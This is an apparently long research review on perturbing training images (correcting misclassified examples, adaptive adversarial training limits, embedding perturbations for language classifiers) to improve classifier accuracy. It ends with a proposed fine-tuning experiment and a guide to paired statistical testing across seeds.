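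Perturbing every example in a training set towards its label can be harmful. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) proves this for a simplified classification problem. Adversarial training on such data could fail because the classifier relied on the fragile features that the perturbations had strengthened. It still produced a robust classifier when the data had been perturbed against the labels. AdCorDA perturbs at most a few per cent of the images, so its risk is much lower.

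Other researchers perturb images to prevent anyone from training a useful network on them. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) does this using simple linear classifiers. When part of a training set was clean and the rest was perturbed, the perturbed part helped no more than an additional 20% of clean data. So a network may not learn much from perturbed images, even if their labels are correct and the pictures are nearly unchanged.

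No replication of AdCorDA or direct follow-up to it appears to have been published as of October 2026. The most similar recent methods work on whole classes instead of individual mistakes and do not change the images. *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026) perturbs the activations in a hidden layer and reports consistent improvements over existing methods. *Gradient Perturbation* (2026) strengthens the training signal from classes the network classifies badly and weakens it for classes it classifies well. Correcting a mistake has the opposite effect, because it weakens the training signal from an image the network got wrong.

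## What is gained and lost when the perturbation is too small to change the answer?

Rozsa and colleagues' third suggestion is to move a misclassified image towards its label but stop before the network gets it right. One can also move a correctly classified image towards misclassification and stop before the network gets it wrong. A brief search found no direct test of partly corrected mistakes from 2026 or earlier. Many papers study small perturbations of correctly classified images, but most are about robustness and compare their networks with other robust networks.

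### Partly corrected mistakes

In the linear classifier, correcting a mistake weakens its pull on the weights. How much a partial correction weakens it depends on how wrong the classifier was initially. The table gives the pull under the logistic loss.

| Margin of the mistake | Unperturbed | Half corrected | Three quarters corrected | Moved to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
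| −2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

At a margin of −4, a half-corrected image keeps 90% of its pull, while one moved to the boundary keeps 51%. This helps if the label is right, because the network keeps learning from its worst mistakes at nearly full strength. But partial correction gives little protection if the label is wrong, which is most likely among the most confident mistakes.

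The third suggestion, partial correction, therefore lies between retraining on raw mistakes and retraining on corrected ones. In the linear classifier with FFA perturbations, it amounts to retraining on the raw mistakes at a slightly lower learning rate. A deep network could behave differently, but it would be surprising if partial correction did much better than both of the other methods.

The theory behind AdCorDA gives a reason to try perturbations too small to change the network's answer. Shen and colleagues point out that a change of weights can replace a change of input as long as the perturbation lowers the loss, even if the answer stays the same. However, their run with failed corrections doesn't test this, because its attack wasn't aimed at the labelled class and they suspect it raised the loss on those images.

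Another of their attacks, a single step towards the label, left 1,331 of the ResNet-34's mistakes on CIFAR-100 uncorrected. Most of these images had presumably moved closer to their labels, which would make them partly corrected examples. They could have supplied a real test, but AdCorDA discarded them.

Two other methods come close. Zhou and colleagues' training sets probably include partly corrected mistakes, but these are mixed with many other kinds of image, so their effect alone is unknown. *Self corrective Perturbations for Semantic Segmentation and Classification* (2017) corrects mistakes when the network is in use. The method computes an error gradient from the network's own prediction, uses it to perturb the image, and has the network classify the image again. It never changes the network's weights, so it provides no evidence about fine-tuning.

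### Correct images that stay correct

Moving a correctly classified image towards an error strengthens its pull, even if the answer stays the same. An image with a margin of 4 has a pull of 0.018. Halfway to the boundary, the pull rises to 0.12, which is more than six times as much but only about a quarter of the pull at the boundary. However, a small perturbation is less likely to change the image's true class than a large one, and the network doesn't have to fit images that lie far inside another class's region.

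Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, worked out how training at a given size affects an image's distance to the decision boundary, $d$. (They call this distance the margin. Elsewhere in this text, the margin is a difference between scores.) They found three cases for a perturbation limit $\epsilon$:

- If $\epsilon$ equals $d$, lowering the loss on the perturbed image increases $d$.
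- If $\epsilon$ is smaller than $d$, it increases a lower bound on $d$.
- If $\epsilon$ is larger than $d$, it increases only an upper bound on $d$, and the boundary can move closer to the image.

Suppose the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the labelled class's score is $\delta - 5$ after a perturbation of size $\delta$, so the answer changes at $\delta = 5$. Training with $\epsilon = 8$ might change this difference to $0.5(\delta - 4)$. At $\delta = 8$ the difference falls from 3 to 2, as intended, but a smaller perturbation, of size 4, is now enough to change the answer.

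Training with a small perturbation can also move the boundary closer to the image. For example, training with $\epsilon = 3$ might change the function to $3(\delta - 4)$. The difference at 3 falls from −2 to −3, and the boundary again moves from 5 to 4. The theorem guarantees that the point where the difference reaches −2 moves outwards, here from 3 to 3.33. This protects a zone around the image, even if the boundary moves closer.

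### Three ways to choose the size

In friendly adversarial training, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, PGD stops soon after the answer becomes wrong. The aim is to find, for each image,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \min_k J(\theta, x+\delta, k) \ge \rho.$$

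The method picks the lowest-loss perturbation that makes the network rank a wrong class above the correct one by at least $\rho$. In practice, the program checks the network's answer before each step. Once the answer is wrong, the program takes $\tau$ more steps, usually between 0 and 3, then stops. If the answer stays correct, it takes all the allowed steps.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep perturbed images of different classes from mixing. They trained an eight-layer network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the activations in one of its last layers. The two classes overlapped heavily after the full attack but stayed mostly apart with $\tau = 0$.

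Ding and colleagues' max-margin training aims for the boundary itself. It runs PGD once to find a direction, then uses a line search to find the crossing point. For the search it replaces the strongest rival's score with a smooth combination of all the rivals' scores, and looks for the point where

$$\log \sum_{j \ne y} e^{f_j} = f_y.$$

At this point the labelled class has a probability of exactly one half. No other class can have more than that, so the network still gives the labelled answer or, at worst, is tied. With ten classes, if the other nine were equally likely, the labelled class would lead each of them by 2.2 in score. Max-margin training thus perturbs images by slightly less than it takes to change the answer. It does this only for images closer to the boundary than a maximum distance, $d_{\max}$, so it does not specifically push the others further away.

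Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, adjust the limit for each image by trial and error. They store a limit for every training image and update it once per epoch:

1. Attack the image with a slightly larger limit than last time. If the network still answers correctly, move towards the larger limit.
2. Otherwise, attack with the old limit. If the network answers correctly, keep it.
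3. If it doesn't, move towards a slightly smaller limit.

The limit settles near the largest perturbation size at which the attack still fails. Most runs start with about ten warm-up epochs at one fixed limit, because an untrained network gets nearly everything wrong, which would make all the limits shrink.

| Method | Images the network gets right | Images it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly, $\tau = 0$ | Just past the boundary, or short of it if the attack fails | Unperturbed |
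| Max-margin | At the boundary or just short of it | Unperturbed |
| Instance-adaptive | Near the boundary, usually short of it | Unperturbed |

None of these methods moves a mistake towards its label, so they don't test the third suggestion even indirectly. (With $\tau$ above 0, friendly training pushes mistakes further away from their labels.)

*Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) describes an older method whose perturbations often stop well short of the decision boundary. The method looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, keeps its direction, and rescales it to a fixed small length. The length has to be small for the method's linear approximation to hold, and the paper acknowledges that the rescaled perturbation may not cause a misclassification.

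Even ordinary adversarial training uses many perturbations that are too small to change the answer. A network with 46% robust accuracy at 8/255 correctly classifies 46% of test images under attack, and usually a larger share of its training images. Late in training, therefore, the network still correctly classifies many of the perturbed images in each batch.

The unlearning experiments of 2025 also chose a limit for each image, usually between one and two times the smallest one that works.

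### Clean accuracy and robustness

This table compares the three methods with adversarial training at a fixed limit of 8/255. Each pair of figures shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 8/255.

| Method, network and data | Fixed limit | Adapted size |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly, WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 87.30% / 45.80% | 89.34% / 46.13% |
| Max-margin, $d_{\max}$ = 12/255, CIFAR-10 | 85.14% / 46.47% | 88.59% / 43.42% |
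| Max-margin, $d_{\max}$ = 32/255, CIFAR-10 | 85.14% / 46.47% | 84.36% / 47.18% |
| Instance-adaptive, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.20% / 42.36% | 87.26% / 41.16% |
| Instance-adaptive, WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 86.85% / 44.84% | 91.34% / 46.54% |
| Instance-adaptive, ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 55.11% / 19.91% | 63.90% / 17.11% |
| Instance-adaptive, WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 59.58% / 25.49% | 68.80% / 24.36% |

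(The attacks differ, so robust accuracy is comparable only within a row. Friendly training's fixed-limit figures come from another group's paper.)

Adapting the perturbation size usually raised clean accuracy by 2 to 9 points and changed robust accuracy by no more than about 3. Only max-margin training with the largest $d_{\max}$ lost clean accuracy. The gains were largest on CIFAR-100, perhaps because more images lie close to another class when there are 100 classes.

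Zhang and colleagues conclude that a network can become robust without losing accuracy on natural images. Their tables don't support this, because they compare friendly training only with other adversarial methods. Balaji and colleagues trained an ordinary WideResNet of the same size that reached 95.50% on CIFAR-10, 6 points more than the network from friendly training. Their adapted WideResNet scored 4 points lower than the ordinary one on CIFAR-10 and 11 points lower on CIFAR-100.

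The robustness is also less secure than it appears in the table. Balaji and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-10 WideResNet with perturbations computed on a second copy of the network, trained in the same way. Accuracy under these attacks was 62.77% with the fixed limit and 58.20% with adapted limits, although adapting the limits had raised accuracy under direct attack. (Another of their tables gives the same network's clean accuracy as 90.67%, so one of the two figures is a mistake.) In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein ran AutoAttack on the max-margin network with the largest $d_{\max}$ and measured a robust accuracy of about 41% instead of 47%.

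Researchers can partly choose whether the gain goes to clean or robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the training limit of the friendly network to 16/255, its clean accuracy fell to 87.00%, about the same as with standard adversarial training, but its robust accuracy rose to 49.86%. In other experiments, with five repeats each, clean accuracy kept falling as $\tau$ grew, while robust accuracy levelled off after about two extra steps.

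Early stopping also saves computation. A ten-step attack needs ten backward passes for each batch. Friendly training needs fewer, especially early in training, when one or two steps are enough to make the network misclassify an example. Max-margin and instance-adaptive training don't save computation, because they have to search for the right perturbation size.

### Varying a single limit

Ding and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with one perturbation limit for all images and varied that limit between runs. In some runs, they raised it gradually from zero over the first 50 epochs.

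| Training limit | Clean accuracy | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| 8/255, raised gradually | 85.63% | 46.19% | 12.22% |
| 16/255, raised gradually | 70.68% | 47.00% | 21.72% |
| 24/255, raised gradually | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% |

Doubling the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 16 points and didn't help against attacks at 8/255. At 24/255 the network learned almost nothing, with accuracy near the 10% expected from guessing. It did learn when the limit was raised gradually during training. This fits the theory: early in training the boundary is close to most images, so a large perturbation overshoots it and the guarantee doesn't apply.

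Ding and colleagues also measured the distance to the boundary for 500 training images, in a comparison that limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation. After training with a fixed limit, 37.8% of the images were practically on the boundary or on the wrong side of it, compared with 20.4% after max-margin training. Training with the fixed limit had moved the easy images further from the boundary but had not done the same for the hard ones, which matter most for accuracy.

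Balaji and colleagues trained networks with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 8/255, in steps of 1/255. Each smaller limit gave higher clean accuracy and less robustness. Instance-adaptive training gave higher clean accuracy than these networks at the same robustness. So the benefit comes from varying the limit between images, since lowering it equally for all of them would not have achieved the same result.

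So far, only the EfficientNets trained with AdvProp have gained clean accuracy over ordinary training from a small perturbation limit. None of the methods in this section uses AdvProp's separate batch-normalisation layers.

### Transfer to new tasks

A network trained on one set of images is often fine-tuned for another task. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* mainly examines starting networks that were trained adversarially. Adversarial training made these networks less accurate on ImageNet, but after fine-tuning on a new dataset they were often more accurate than ordinary ones. The best limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length was 3 for CIFAR-10 and about ten times smaller for most other datasets.

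An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.3 typically changes each value by about 0.0008, or a fifth of one brightness level. Perturbations this small rarely change a robust network's answer, but training on them still improved transfer. Here the network is first trained on adversarial images and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones, which is the reverse of what Rozsa and colleagues proposed.

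### Ordinary corruptions

Noise, blur, fog and compression also alter images, but they are not designed to exploit the network's weaknesses. Balaji and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on 19 such corruptions, none of which they had used in training.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, corrupted | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.21% | 72.71% | 95.50% | 78.35% |
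| Fixed limit of 8/255 | 83.20% | 73.73% | 86.85% | 77.99% |
| Instance-adaptive | 87.26% | 78.82% | 91.34% | 83.13% |
| Instance-adaptive, no warm-up | 89.62% | 81.10% | 92.62% | 84.92% |

Adversarial training with a fixed limit made almost no difference to accuracy on corrupted images. Adapting the limits without a warm-up raised that accuracy by 8.4 points on the ResNet-18 and 6.6 on the WideResNet, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.6 and 2.9 points. These two networks were also the least robust of the adversarially trained ones, with about 38% and 41% accuracy under attack. This tradeoff could suit someone who expects blurred or noisy images but no attackers.

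The result didn't hold on ImageNet, where Balaji and colleagues measured corruption error on a normalised scale (lower is better). A ResNet-50 scored 76.69 after ordinary training, 95.48 with a fixed limit of 16/255 and 85.21 with adapted limits. The order was the same for two larger ResNets. One likely reason is that the adapted ResNet-50 had lost 13 points of clean accuracy (62.71%, compared with 75.80%), and a network that misclassifies more clean images will also misclassify more corrupted ones.

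The ImageNet runs also show what the smaller perturbations give up in robustness. Under attacks of 4/255 and 8/255, the adapted ResNet-50 beat the fixed-limit one, by 10.6 and 5.5 points. At 12/255 it was behind by 4.8 points, and at 16/255 by 13.1. (These attacks each aimed at a random wrong class, which makes them easier to withstand than attacks that accept any error.)

### When the image itself is ambiguous

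Balaji and colleagues think a single limit harms accuracy because some images lie so close to another class that a perturbation within the limit can change what they show. In their main example, a small blurry bird turns into something like a deer. Training the network to call everything within 8/255 of that picture a bird would make it misclassify real deer that look similar.

The limits their method chose fit this explanation. Images with small limits were often ambiguous, and visibly changed class when perturbed by 16/255, while images with large limits stayed recognisable. But the evidence for this is a selection of pictures in the paper, with no count or test with human viewers. The method also can't distinguish an ambiguous image from a clear one that is hard for the network to classify, since both would get small limits.

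One can also keep the larger perturbation and change the label. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, describes a method that picks points between an early and a late adversarial version of an image. The method gives each point a soft label, which spreads the probability over several classes according to the point's distance from the original image. Another method in the survey trains the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows. Either could reduce the damage when a perturbation has moved an image towards another class, though the soft labels rely on distance from the original being a fair measure of how much the content has changed.

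### Language classifiers

A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a word can only be replaced with a different word. However, a language model first converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a program can change those numbers by arbitrarily small amounts. The perturbed embeddings usually don't correspond to any real sentence. Three methods from 2020 used such perturbations to improve accuracy on ordinary text. Two of them did so while fine-tuning a pretrained model, which makes them closer to the face study's proposal than most work on images is.

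FreeLB, by Chen Zhu and colleagues, takes several gradient steps to find a perturbation of limited length that raises the loss. It also computes the gradient for the model's parameters at each step, then updates them with the average of these gradients. The average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for the much stronger RoBERTa-large. With $K$ steps, each update needs about $K$ forward and backward passes instead of one, so three steps roughly triple the computation needed for fine-tuning.

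SMART, by Haoming Jiang and colleagues, penalises the model if a small perturbation of the embeddings changes its output. It also keeps each update close to the previous parameters. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, BERT-base's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.6%. Some of this gain may come from the restriction on the updates. Finding the perturbation adds a forward and a backward pass even with a single gradient step, and computing the penalty requires running the model again on the perturbed text.

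ALUM, by Xiaodong Liu and colleagues, applies a similar penalty mainly during pretraining. Unlike most of the image experiments, it includes a control showing that the gain wasn't just the result of longer training. RoBERTa had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, and continuing its pretraining in the ordinary way brought no significant improvement, while continuing it with perturbed embeddings did.

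All three methods set a maximum length for the perturbation and use whatever the attack finds within it, whether or not it changes the model's answer. They slightly improve accuracy on ordinary test data, including for strong pretrained models, whereas robust training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on such data. This may be because the methods smooth the model's response around each training text without forcing it to resist large changes. Language datasets for fine-tuning are also often small, so there is more overfitting to prevent.

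Training on large perturbations has worked less well for text. *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) trained question-answering models to give low-confidence predictions when the text had been heavily altered. The lower confidence often didn't carry over to kinds of alteration not used in training, and accuracy on questions from other sources didn't improve. The paper suggests that the altered texts may have been too unnatural.

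### Rounding

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.004 (1/255) apart. If a program changes a value by less than half of this (about 0.002) and then saves the image, rounding restores the original value.

The fast gradient sign method changes every value by the same amount, so rounding affects every value's change in the same way. A change of 0.4 levels disappears, and one of 0.6 levels becomes a full level. If correcting a mistake takes a change of one level, no partly corrected version of that image along the same direction can be stored.

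FFA changes some pixels much more than others, so part of its perturbation can remain after rounding. The next table shows estimates of how much remains for a linear classifier whose weights follow a bell curve. The first column is the standard deviation of the pixel changes before rounding.

| Typical change | Values still changed after rounding | Share of the effect on the score that survives |
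|---|---|---|
| 0.5 levels | 32% | 99% |
| 0.25 levels | 4.6% | 43% |
| 0.125 levels | 0.006% | 0.2% |

Rounding barely matters when the perturbation is half a level, because the large changes round up, the small ones round down, and the two errors nearly cancel. Smaller perturbations lose much more of their effect. Halving the perturbation from 0.5 to 0.25 levels should halve its effect on the score, but after rounding only 22% of the effect is left. Someone who aims for half-corrected images and saves them as ordinary files could end up fine-tuning on images close to the raw mistakes.

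Rozsa and colleagues round all the images they generate to whole pixel values, although the iterative form of FFA keeps fractional values while it searches. Bastani and colleagues avoided losing their adversarial examples to rounding by pushing them well past the boundary, but a partly corrected example has to stay on the side where it started. The simplest solution is to store the perturbed images as unrounded numbers or to compute them during training, as the three adaptive methods do.

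## How should such a fine-tuning be run and tested?

None of the experiments so far compares the three remedies under equal conditions. The procedure below would do that. Experiments support some of its settings, while others are only reasonable starting points. The numbers are for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images.

1. Set aside 5,000 of the training images for validation, and don't touch the test set until the end.
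2. Train the network on the other 45,000 images until it converges.
3. List the training images it gets wrong.
4. Have people check the labels of those images.
5. Find the minimal perturbation for each image and make versions at several fractions of it.
6. Mix these with clean images and fine-tune.
7. Choose all settings by clean accuracy on the validation images.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with new random seeds and the chosen settings, then run the test once.

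### Mistakes and their labels

The network has to converge before fine-tuning starts, because almost any further training improves a network that hasn't converged. This may explain much of the gain that Rozsa and colleagues got from hard positives. A simple check is to continue ordinary training for as long as the fine-tuning will last. If validation accuracy still rises, the network needs more training before the experiment starts.

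Some converged networks make too few mistakes to work with. One of the AdCorDA networks got only nine training images wrong, and altering nine images can't teach us much, however it is done. In that case, a harder dataset is a better choice. The ResNet-34 made about 2,500 mistakes on CIFAR-100, which is enough.

At least two people should check each mistake, seeing the dataset's label and the network's answer in random order so that they don't know which is which. They should also check a random sample of images the network got right, since a network can learn to reproduce label errors. Every run, including the control, should then use the corrected labels. Otherwise the perturbations would appear to cause a gain that came from better labels, and on CelebA that gain was larger than any from perturbing images.

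### Making the perturbed images

A line search finds the smallest perturbation that corrects each mistake. If that perturbation has length 0.40, the partly corrected versions at 25%, 50% and 75% use perturbations of length 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and the corrected version at 102% uses one of length 0.41. For adversarial examples, the same search starts from correctly classified images.

The evidence favours perturbing examples only just past the decision boundary. Fine-tuning worked with 1.02 and 1.05 times the minimal perturbation, but doubling it reduced robustness. Raising a fixed perturbation limit can also lower clean accuracy. When Jeddi and colleagues raised theirs from 8/255 to 10/255 on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 23.29% to 25.12%, but clean accuracy fell from 68.15% to 66.57%.

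The search will fail on some mistakes. The fairest solution is to treat those as ordinary training images in every run, so that all the runs that alter mistakes alter the same ones. Shen and colleagues discarded the images on which an attack failed, so each attack had a different training set.

People should also look at a sample of the perturbed images to confirm that the labels still fit. In *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning*, Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2022) showed 25 people 40 photographs that an image generator had altered to fool a classifier, and the class seemed to have changed in 5% of cases. Pixel perturbations near the minimal size should change the class less often, but the check is still worth doing because it takes little effort.

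It is less clear whether to store the perturbed images or regenerate them as the network changes. Work on robustness favours regenerating them, since a network can learn to resist one fixed set. But Jeddi and colleagues describe an earlier method, ATTA, that saves time by reusing perturbations, because examples from earlier epochs still fool the network in later ones.

Regenerated corrections also have a drawback, because once the network classifies the original image correctly, there is nothing left to correct and the run becomes ordinary training on that image. Stored images are therefore simpler for a short comparison of the remedies. After each epoch, the program should record how many stored images still have the intended effect. If most no longer do, a second experiment can regenerate them. Regenerating 2,500 images with ten gradient steps each takes 25,000 gradient computations, a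 little over half an ordinary epoch.

### The fine-tuning run

The early experiments used anything from a handful of perturbed images to only perturbed images, and none of them varied the share of perturbed images while holding everything else constant. A cautious starting share is about 10%, or 13 images in each batch of 128. At that share, each of 2,500 mistakes would appear about twice per epoch. With only 80 mistakes, each would appear more than 60 times and the network would probably memorise them, so the share should be smaller when there are few mistakes.

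Jeddi and colleagues start with a low learning rate, which is a sensible precaution because networks tend to forget what they have learned when trained on a new kind of image. The best rate for clean accuracy is unknown, so it makes sense to try a hundredth, a thirtieth and a tenth of the highest rate used in the original training. The control run needs the same search, or the comparison will favour the method being tested.

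The spread in accuracy between repeated runs can show that a learning rate is too high. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 at each of several learning rates. A rate of 0.5 gave the highest average accuracy and the smallest spread. Doubling it raised the standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 percentage points, but Jordan estimates that the variance in the networks' real quality grew fivefold. These networks were trained from scratch, so the pattern may differ in fine-tuning.

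Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, fine-tuned ordinary pretrained networks for new tasks on adversarial images made with PGD. Even a perturbation limit of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and a limit of 4/255 lowered it by at least 10%. Starting with no perturbation and raising the limit to 4/255 during training gave higher clean accuracy than a fixed limit in all 30 combinations of six networks and five datasets. For a vision transformer learning to tell bird species apart, clean accuracy was 73.40% with the rising limit and 42.82% with the fixed one.

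A converged network that stays on its own task would probably benefit less, because it has already learned that task. Part of the problem in those experiments was that the perturbations delayed learning the new task, by more than 30 epochs in one case. The schedule also ends with the strongest perturbations, which suits training for robustness. For clean accuracy, the EfficientNet experiments suggest ending with a few epochs on clean images, and every run in the comparison would need the same ending.

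**Batch normalisation.** Using separate batch-normalisation layers for adversarial images made a large difference to a ResNet-50 in AdvProp, but half of its training images were adversarial. In the earlier example of a single unit, equal numbers of clean and adversarial images shifted the clean mean to −0.45, but 10% adversarial images shift it only to −0.10. At 10%, a simpler option is to freeze the means and standard deviations at their values from the original training. None of the studies compares these two options for a short run aimed at clean accuracy, so they are worth comparing on the validation images.

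**Selection.** An accuracy of 94% measured on 5,000 validation images has a standard error of 0.34 percentage points. This is precise enough to reject bad settings but hardly enough to rank good ones, so it is best to try few settings and average each one's accuracy over several seeds.

Picking the best seed is usually useless. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and split the test set in half. The best quarter of the networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

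### Seven runs that separate the remedies

All seven runs start from the same converged network and make the same number of updates, for example 3,700 (about ten epochs). Each batch contains 115 ordinary training images, and the runs differ in what fills the other 13 places.

| Run | Images in the 13 places | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random training images | Starting network | Longer training |
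| Deletion | Random training images, after removing all the mistakes | Ordinary | Leaving out the mistakes |
| Uncorrected | Mistakes as they are | Ordinary | Extra weight on the mistakes |
| Noise | Mistakes with random noise as long as the correction | Uncorrected | Any change of that size |
| Partly corrected | Mistakes moved halfway to the boundary | Uncorrected | Partial correction |
| Corrected | Mistakes moved just past the boundary | Uncorrected and noise | Correction, and the direction of the change |
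| Adversarial | Correctly classified images moved just past the boundary | Ordinary | Adversarial perturbation |

The four runs that put mistakes in these places use them nowhere else, so the network in the corrected run never trains on their unaltered versions. The adversarial run uses as many different images as there are mistakes, chosen at random from those the network gets right.

Comparing corrected with uncorrected mistakes matters most for the second remedy. The two should give nearly the same result in a linear classifier. If corrected mistakes do clearly better in a deep network, the perturbation has an effect that the linear calculation leaves out. AdCorDA included neither the run on uncorrected mistakes nor the ordinary run.

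The noise run checks whether the direction of the perturbation matters. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so a step in a random direction typically changes the score only about 1/55 as much as a step of the same length along the gradient. Noise of that length will therefore correct very few mistakes, although it still makes the training images more varied.

One can also match perturbations by their effect on accuracy. Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (*Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, 2020) adjusted adversarial perturbations and six ordinary distortions, including noise, blur and elastic deformation, until each lowered a ResNet-152's accuracy by about 10 points. They then trained networks on clean images and one type of altered image. Adversarial images lowered clean accuracy on four of the five datasets, the exception being CIFAR-10. Elastic deformation, wave distortion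 and occlusion (covering part of the image) didn't lower it on any dataset, and on CIFAR-10 all six distortions raised it.

The ResNet-152 started with a clean accuracy of only 87.86% on CIFAR-10, which is low for such a large network, so that gain may be easy to get. Even so, ordinary distortions take almost no compute to make, and someone who only wants a more accurate classifier should add a run with them. If that run does as well as the best of the three remedies, they have no reason to search for perturbations.

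### Is a difference of 30 images real?

Suppose the corrected run reaches 94.3% on the 10,000 test images and the uncorrected run 94.0%, a difference of 30 images. If each network had its own random sample of test images, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.943 \times 0.057 + 0.940 \times 0.060}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0033,$$

or 0.33 points. The difference of 0.3 points would be less than one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

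Both networks classify the same images, however, and most images are easy or hard for both. Only images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong carry information about the difference. Suppose the corrected network alone is right on 130 images and the uncorrected one alone on 100. If the networks were equally good, each of these 230 images would be as likely to favour one as the other. The paired test, known as McNemar's test, gives

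$$z = \frac{130 - 100}{\sqrt{130 + 100}} \approx 1.98.$$

That is just past the usual threshold of 1.96. The result is borderline, because the p-value rises from 0.048 to about 0.056 when the test is corrected for the counts being whole numbers. If the counts had been 330 and 300, the difference would still be 30 images, but $z$ would be only 1.20. Readers can't do this test if a paper reports only the two accuracies.

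The paired test also makes wrong test labels easier to find. Only the 230 images affect the result, so people can recheck all of them in an afternoon, without knowing which network gave which answer.

Even a clear result would show only that one network is better than another, not that the method is better, because a second run of the same method gives a different network. Jordan's 60,000 networks differed only in their random seed. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst were 1.4 points apart. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), David Picard fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 50 seeds, and accuracy ranged from 75.25% to 75.69%. This 0.44-point range is almost as large as the half-point gain from a single run with hard positives on GoogLeNet.

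Most of this variation doesn't reflect real differences between the networks. Jordan found that, after long training, networks make their errors on different test images almost independently. If a fraction $\varepsilon_i$ of the networks gets image $i$ wrong, independence predicts a variance in test accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i (1 - \varepsilon_i).$$

For CIFAR-10 this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The small excess implies that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary by only about 0.03 points. The same sum implies that two such networks typically disagree on about 420 test images, meaning that exactly one of them is right. Two networks fine-tuned from the same starting network probably disagree on fewer.

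Short training runs and fine-tuning can be much less stable. Jordan estimates a real standard deviation of 0.52 points for training runs of only four epochs. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The real standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. Nobody knows in advance how stable a new fine-tuning recipe will be, so the experiment has to measure the spread between runs.

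Each seed should therefore have its own converged network and its own seven runs. Two runs can then be compared by subtracting one's accuracy from the other's for each seed and averaging the differences across seeds. The next table shows the expected width of the 95% confidence interval if each accuracy varies independently by 0.15 points.

| Seeds | 95% interval around the average difference |
|---|---|
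| 3 | ±0.53 points |
| 5 | ±0.26 points |
| 10 | ±0.15 points |
| 20 | ±0.10 points |

Three seeds, a common number in published work, can't establish a gain of 0.3 points. An example from October 2026 is similar. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), two versions of an image classifier differed by 0.10 points over three seeds, with an interval from −0.62 to 0.82. The paper rightly says that this doesn't show the two to be equally good either. Ten seeds would be a sensible minimum for the gains discussed here. (These intervals cover variation between runs on one test set. A second test set is still useful, because all the networks share whatever is unusual about the first.)

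With eight comparisons in the table of runs, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is roughly a third. It is best to name the main comparison in advance and require a p-value below about 0.006 for the others.

### Signs of failure

**The gain is confined to one attack.** Christensen and colleagues altered 50,000 ImageNet training images with each of three attacks and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each resulting set. Their own attack, adversarial pivotal tuning (APT), finds the input that makes an image generator reproduce a photograph, then adjusts the generator until its output fools the classifier. For example, it may remove the text from an airship. The other two attacks, PGD and SSAH, make small changes to the pixels. The researchers then ran new attacks against each fine-tuned network, using 3,000 validation images.

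| Fine-tuned on | Accuracy under APT | Under PGD | Under SSAH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.7% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| APT images | 60.2% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| PGD images | 51.2% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| SSAH images | 54.6% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| All three | 56.5% | 3.0% | 0.9% |

Fine-tuning on PGD images raised accuracy under PGD by 0.6 points, or 18 images, which could be chance. It lowered accuracy under APT by 6.5 points, far too much to be chance. Christensen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on all three attacks improves performance, but accuracy under APT fell by 1.2 points. They don't report clean accuracy after fine-tuning, so the drop under APT might partly reflect a general loss of accuracy. Testing every network on clean images and on at least one attack not used in training can detect this kind of failure.

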